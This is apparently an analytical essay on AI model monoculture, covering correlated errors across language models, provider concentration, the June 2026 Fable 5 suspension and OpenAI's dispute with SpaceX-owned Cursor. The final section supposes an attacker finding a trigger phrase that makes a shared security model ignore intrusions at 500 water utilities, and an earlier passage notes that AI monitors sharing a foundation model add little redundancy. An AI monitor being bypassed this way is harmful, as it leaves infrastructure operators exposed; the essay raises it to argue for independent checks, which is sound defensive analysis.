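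In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise evaluators would, because the shared rule's failures are correlated (summarized in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026). Suppose the best model catches 90 percent of dangerous software flaws, and two weaker models catch 80 percent each. A company choosing for itself would pick the best model. Two companies that both did so would miss the same 10 percent of flaws, but if each used a different weaker model and they shared their findings, they would miss only 4 percent, assuming the models' mistakes are independent.

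AI systems with different names can still make the same mistakes. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied the hypothesis that systems built from the same components, such as training data or an underlying model, tend to produce correlated results. They were concerned about people whom every system rejects, such as a job applicant who fails at every company because all the companies use the same software. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

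Kim and colleagues looked at 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had been guessing. Being made by the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

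In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of them may have been poor candidates, so shared error may not explain the whole difference. Still, the judgments of 20 decision-makers with a choice of models can be far from independent.

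### How many independent models are there?

Copies of one model provide little redundancy. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten agents running the same model on 50 forecasting questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, so the ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. As with AI monitors that share a foundation model, adding more copies soon stops helping. At that correlation, even a million agents would be worth fewer than 1.5 independent forecasters. A market of ten agents was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single agent 70.2 percent, so the extra agents brought no measurable benefit.

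Models from different companies can also make closely correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how many defects the models share, because an event nobody could have predicted makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, however independently they worked. For some questions, the models may also have seen the outcome in their training data.

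*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a more general version of this objection. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than chance predicts, even if they have nothing else in common. The amount of excess agreement a study finds therefore depends on how much agreement it assumes independent models would show. This is a good reason not to blame every correlation on shared training data. But correlation caused by difficulty still undermines the case for redundancy, because a software flaw that is too hard for any model to find will stay hidden however many holders look for it. Training models separately helps with a shared bias, but a hard problem requires a better model.

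*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) directly measured how often all models fail on the same problem. All 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2 percent, with a plausible range of 3.0 to 8.1 percent. A calculation based on how closely pairs of models resembled each other had predicted only 2.1 percent. Checking only that any two models differed reasonably often would therefore have led someone to underestimate how often all of them failed. The 5.2 percent is a share of math problems and doesn't measure the yearly chance of a disaster, but it is the same kind of floor as the 0.5 percent in the table.

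Research on code is more encouraging. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) used a score on which 0 means that two programs fail on the same inputs no more often than they would if their failures were independent. The pair of models with the most distinct failures scored 0.80, and the most correlated pair of weak models scored 2.40. Stronger models had more distinct failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found the opposite for multiple-choice questions. Failures across repeated attempts by the same model were still strongly correlated.

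Combining different models does reduce failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, mixing models made the results more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Choosing the right combination of models mattered far more than varying the programming language or the prompts.

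"Builder, Defender, Breaker" also explains that different vendors' models may fail alike because vendors train on overlapping public data, copy or adapt the same underlying models, and aim to do well on the same tests. Distillation especially complicates the case for more holders. It lets more companies build strong models, but a company that trains its model on Claude's answers may also copy Claude's mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting providers.

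### Three providers and 88 percent

Kostanyan writes that three providers account for roughly 88 percent of US businesses' production use of language models through APIs. The figure comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. They estimated Anthropic's share at 40 percent, OpenAI's at 27 percent and Google's at 21 percent. They surveyed about 500 American decision-makers, weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI applications, and compared the results with published financial figures.

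The shares approximate money spent, so they understate how much cheap models are used. Menlo has also invested heavily in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025), so its finding about which company leads calls for caution. The same three companies had 77 percent in Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), but that estimate came from a smaller survey of 150 people, so part of the apparent rise may reflect the change of sample.

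This market is concentrated, but three providers could be plenty to keep a service running. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of failing each year, all three would fail together about once in 8,000 years. A shortage of capacity is more likely. If the provider with 40 percent of the market stopped working, the others would have to do two-thirds more work and might not have the chips. A larger problem is that all three are American companies, so a single government can order them all to stop.

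### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to deny both models to foreign nationals, effective immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

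According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. The company also had to restore Fable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A customer buying Fable from Anthropic and all three clouds would have lost all four suppliers. According to DW, OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so switching to another American company might not have fully solved the problem either.

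The suspension was an inconvenience for most customers, because Anthropic's other models kept working and a business could go back to the one it had used the week before. But the users who lost Mythos 5 included the selected defenders who had it for cybersecurity work. A group of US organizations regained access after the government approved it on June 26, and other partners had to wait longer. The defenders' head start may last only a few months, and two weeks is a significant part of that, so the interruption has at least some bearing on the risk of catastrophe.

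*Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, a Hindustan Times editorial, argues that open weights end the dependence on a single supplier that lets "one government switch off national capability overnight." That is true of the model itself, but a country that runs the weights on rented foreign chips could still be cut off from the chips, so it needs its own machines and electricity too. The US Commerce Department, for example, recently announced a rule intended to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

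### The cutoff that never happened

The other widely discussed withdrawal arose from a commercial dispute. On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had just bought, and proposed to end access on November 12. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

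Cursor would probably have coped. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that OpenAI's models served 5 percent of Cursor's customers, according to Cursor's chief executive, and that Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. In the end, OpenAI let the deadline pass without cutting anyone off. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. (Grok Build is Cursor's new name.)

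The case is only about business continuity, but it shows why a developer might want to keep the power to withdraw access. OpenAI got better terms after threatening to use that power. A copy that nobody can take away protects honest customers from an unreasonable provider, but it also prevents a reasonable provider from cutting off criminals.

Cursor was partly protected because it had built a model, Composer 2, on the open weights of Kimi K2.5, and OpenAI couldn't take that model away. But Composer 2, like every other product built on those weights, may have inherited flaws from Kimi. Cursor also told two congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models, so holding the weights didn't free it from political pressure at home.

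### When a failure becomes a catastrophe

An outage or a withdrawal of access becomes catastrophic only if vital systems can't run without the model and nobody can restore them. Businesses don't seem to depend on AI in this way yet. By Menlo's figures, coding accounted for $4 billion of the $7.3 billion that companies spent on AI for particular departments, and programmers can write code without AI for a few weeks. An electricity company would be more vulnerable if it let a model balance its grid and no longer employed anyone who could do it by hand. It would need a backup on its own premises, either a second model or trained staff, but that wouldn't require the public to have the weights.

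Theft can contribute to catastrophe once a model has a sufficiently dangerous ability that thieves can't get elsewhere. Capture of a provider can contribute if whoever takes over gains a decisive advantage, which other strong holders might prevent. Commey's baseline comparison of release policies leaves out any one-time loss from a compromised or politically captured provider under closed access, though he varies this in later calculations. If such a capture is likely, closed access deserves a lower score than his baseline gives it.

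A hidden flaw is more dangerous than an ordinary outage because an attacker who discovers it can choose when to use it. Suppose 500 water utilities run the same downloaded model to watch their networks for intruders. An attacker who found a phrase that makes the model ignore an attack could get past all 500 on the same night. A provider hosting the model for them could fix the flaw for every utility at once, but all of them would be exposed until it did. Adding another 500 utilities with the same model would give the attacker more targets. Having each utility check its alerts with a second model, made as independently as possible, would do much more to stop the attacker.
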